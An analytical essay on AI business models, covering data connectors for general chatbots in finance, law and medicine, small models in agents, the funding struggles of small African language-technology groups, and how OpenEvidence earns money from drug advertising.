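Several financial publishers agreed in 2025 to let AI companies connect to their data. Anthropic launched a version of Claude for financial firms in July, with connectors to FactSet, PitchBook, Morningstar and S&P Global, and added Moody's and the London Stock Exchange Group (LSEG) in October. OpenAI announced a connector to LSEG's data in December.

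In science and medicine, the journal publisher Wiley offered a connector for Claude in October 2025. By January 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both launched health products, according to PYMNTS's *OpenEvidence Raises $250 Million for Medical Insights AI Platform*. In law, LexisNexis agreed in June 2025 to supply its case law, statutes and citation checker to Harvey, a legal assistant that runs on general models. Because Harvey is a specialised product, that deal falls between supplying a general chatbot and supplying a narrow system.

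A connected chatbot gives a law firm or bank vetted sources and citations without a small model or a narrow product. It also handles loosely worded questions, follow-ups and client letters. Of the properties that advocates of narrow systems want, it is weakest at declining to answer. When the database returns nothing, the model can still search the web or answer from what it learned in training, and the user may not notice the switch. An administrator can turn off web search but can't stop the model from drawing on its training. Connectors also don't reduce misreading of sources, which caused more of the errors in Westlaw's tool than poor retrieval did.

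Connected chatbots are a bigger threat to companies that license content from others than to companies that own it. FactSet can sell the same data through its own terminal and Claude, while OpenEvidence depends on journals that could also sell to its rivals. OpenEvidence announced that it was the first AI company to sign official partnerships with such publishers, including national organisations for cardiology and cancer care, but this does not mean the deals are exclusive.

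OpenEvidence has also begun working with the chatbot company Anthropic. Landi (2026) reports in *OpenEvidence partners with Anthropic, Penn Medicine to expand physician access to AI* that the two firms will offer OpenEvidence's technology to physicians in poorer countries in Africa and Asia.

### Small models as parts of larger systems

*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, a 2025 paper by Peter Belcak and colleagues at Nvidia, proposes using small models in agents, programs in which a language model carries out a task in many steps. Most of the steps are repetitive, such as choosing a tool, pulling a date out of an email or filling in a form. A small model can learn each of these, and the agent calls a large model only when a step needs it.

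Belcak and colleagues suggest starting with a large model and recording what it does. The developer then groups the recorded requests by type, fine-tunes a small model for each common type and uses it instead of the large model for those requests. After looking at three open-source agents, they estimated that small models could take over between 40% and 70% of the requests, though they based this on their own judgment, not on tests.

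The cost argument for small models is that one with 7 billion parameters can be 10 to 30 times cheaper to run than one up to 25 times its size, according to *Faith in God-like large language models is waning*, a 2025 Economist article summarising a paper. Price changes have since weakened this argument for buyers willing to use a hosted model. GPT-6 Luna costs one eightieth as much per token as Fable 5.2, and an agent can send it the easy steps without any fine-tuning.

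The Economist's best example of a worthwhile small model is IBM's Docling, which turns PDF documents such as receipts into data that a computer can store. Its model has about 250 million parameters, and David Cox of IBM says that a large model would make it too expensive to run. Docling has a defined input and output, much as Gebru recommends, and does not answer questions. Kari Briski, a senior executive at Nvidia, which sells the processors that large models run on, told the magazine that Belcak's paper does not represent the company's strategy.

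OpenEvidence seems to have a similar design. DOTmed describes several models, each trained for a clinical specialty, and a central system that sends each question to the most suitable one. The models' sizes are not public, so this is evidence that they are specialised but not that they are small.

Most evidence on how many organisations have adopted such models comes from people who sell them or advise on them. The Economist cites a projection by the consultancy Gartner that corporate demand for specialised models would grow twice as fast in 2025 as demand for large general ones, though from a much lower base. Gartner's *Domain-Specific Language Models* forecasts revenue of $131 billion in 2035 from such models and the applications that use them. Neither figure measures how many organisations use these models daily.

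Gartner's page is not careful in other respects either. Gartner lists health care both as an early adopter and as an industry with much lower adoption. It promises that specialised models will hallucinate less than general ones, but also warns that they "run the risk of hallucination" and suggests retrieval as an alternative. Cutting development costs by up to 50%, as Gartner promises, would make little difference to the hospital group above, which spends most of its money on specialists.

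### Why investors told small groups to close

Gebru has heard from several small language-technology organisations that they can lose potential investors when a large company enters their field. In her AI Now Institute interview, she recalls that after Meta announced No Language Left Behind, a single model that translates between 200 languages, 55 of them African, potential investors concluded that "Facebook has solved it" and told the small organisations to close.

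According to Gebru, people at OpenAI and elsewhere warned the groups that better models would soon put them out of business, and told them to supply data instead, for very little money. Potential customers told them to come back when they covered more languages. That pushed groups whose strength was knowing Ethiopia or Ghana well to claim that they could serve all of Africa. Gebru is retelling the groups' accounts and gives no names or sums, but the investors' reasoning doesn't depend on Meta's model being good, because the announcement alone was enough to make a small competitor look like a bad investment.

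Gebru's proposed federation would have a common interface, so a company that needs both Ghanaian and Ethiopian languages could deal with the groups together. The groups would share data with each other, but each would keep control of its own collection. Te Hiku Media has already refused to license its Māori recordings to an American company, saying that its work must serve Māori people first.

Gebru also wants the groups to share computing. Her institute, DAIR, calculated that a one-time $400,000 investment would buy a cluster equivalent to cloud services costing almost $2 million a year. At those prices the cluster would pay for itself in about two and a half months, but only if it were constantly busy, as it would be when training models. She does not say whether the $400,000 covers electricity or staff. In the hospital example, a question arrives every 26 seconds on average, so the processors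 would be idle for most of the month. Sharing a cluster among many groups would solve this, which is a good practical argument for the federation.

Acemoglu looks at the same problem from the side of the large companies. The panel that MIT Sloan reported on, where he was a speaker, named three barriers to AI that makes workers more capable:

- Large vendors profit from automation, scale and collecting data, and not from making workers more skilled.
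- General-purpose models do not suit people whose work depends on context, such as electricians and teachers.
- The pursuit of artificial general intelligence draws effort towards systems that do more on their own. Acemoglu called this ambition "the enemy of pro-worker AI".

Connectors partly answer the objection about context because they give a general model access to a field's own data, but only where a publisher has already organised that data. FactSet does this for bankers, but plumbers have no equivalent. The business-model barrier is harder to judge because it explains why OpenAI or Google might not build a tool for nurses, but not why nobody else does. The hospital example suggests a simpler reason, which is that experts' time is expensive and one employer has too few users to spread the cost over.

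### How OpenEvidence makes money

OpenEvidence is free for clinicians and makes money by selling advertising to drug companies. It had raised nearly $700 million by early 2026, when a $250 million round valued it at $12 billion, according to MedCity News' *Thunderstruck By OpenEvidence’s $12B Valuation?* (2026). Sacra's *OpenEvidence* estimates that the company's annualised revenue rose from $7.9 million at the end of 2024 to $150 million a year later and $300 million in July 2026, and puts its valuation at $15 billion.

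Sacra reports about 18 million consultations in December 2025, so OpenEvidence's estimated revenue of $12.5 million a month comes to roughly 69 cents per consultation. At the reported gross margin of 90%, direct costs would be about 7 cents. Fable 5.2 costs the hospital group a similar amount, 8 cents a question, so OpenEvidence could afford a frontier-priced model without giving up much of its margin.

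In 2025, Asplund gave the price of advertising as $70 to $150 per thousand views, or 7 to 15 cents a view. Unless prices have risen, each consultation would need five to ten paid views to bring in 69 cents.

OpenEvidence's user numbers are less certain. MedCity News reported more than 757,000 regular clinician users. STAT's *OpenEvidence makes its pitch to hospitals. ‘We’re not crazy monsters’* gives the company's claim of about 650,000 active US physicians, well over half of the country's doctors, but the company's estimate in Spichak's article was 40%. The counts may define an active user differently.

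STAT also reports doubts about whether advertising can keep OpenEvidence growing. The company is now going directly to hospitals, which UpToDate charges by the seat. In December 2026 it offered its product to every US health system with no licence or integration fees, for use inside the hospital's own patient-record software, according to *OpenEvidence Expands Enterprise Deployment and EHR Integration to Every U.S. Health System* (Pennic, 2026).

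A hospital group that was about to spend around $60,000 a month on its own system can use OpenEvidence, a medical system, for free instead. It would give up control over which sources the system uses, and its doctors would see drug advertising beside medical advice. The June 2026 clinical studies disagreed about whether OpenEvidence or general chatbots gave better answers, and they did not examine whether the advertising influences doctors.

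Few other trades could copy this arrangement. Drug companies pay well to reach doctors because one prescription can bring in thousands of dollars over the years. Most nurses don't prescribe, and a manufacturer of circuit breakers earns little from any one electrician's choice. Tools for nurses and electricians would need subscriptions from employers, a publisher that already sells to the trade, or public money. Acemoglu told the MIT Sloan panel that market forces alone will not produce such tools and that they will need government policy.
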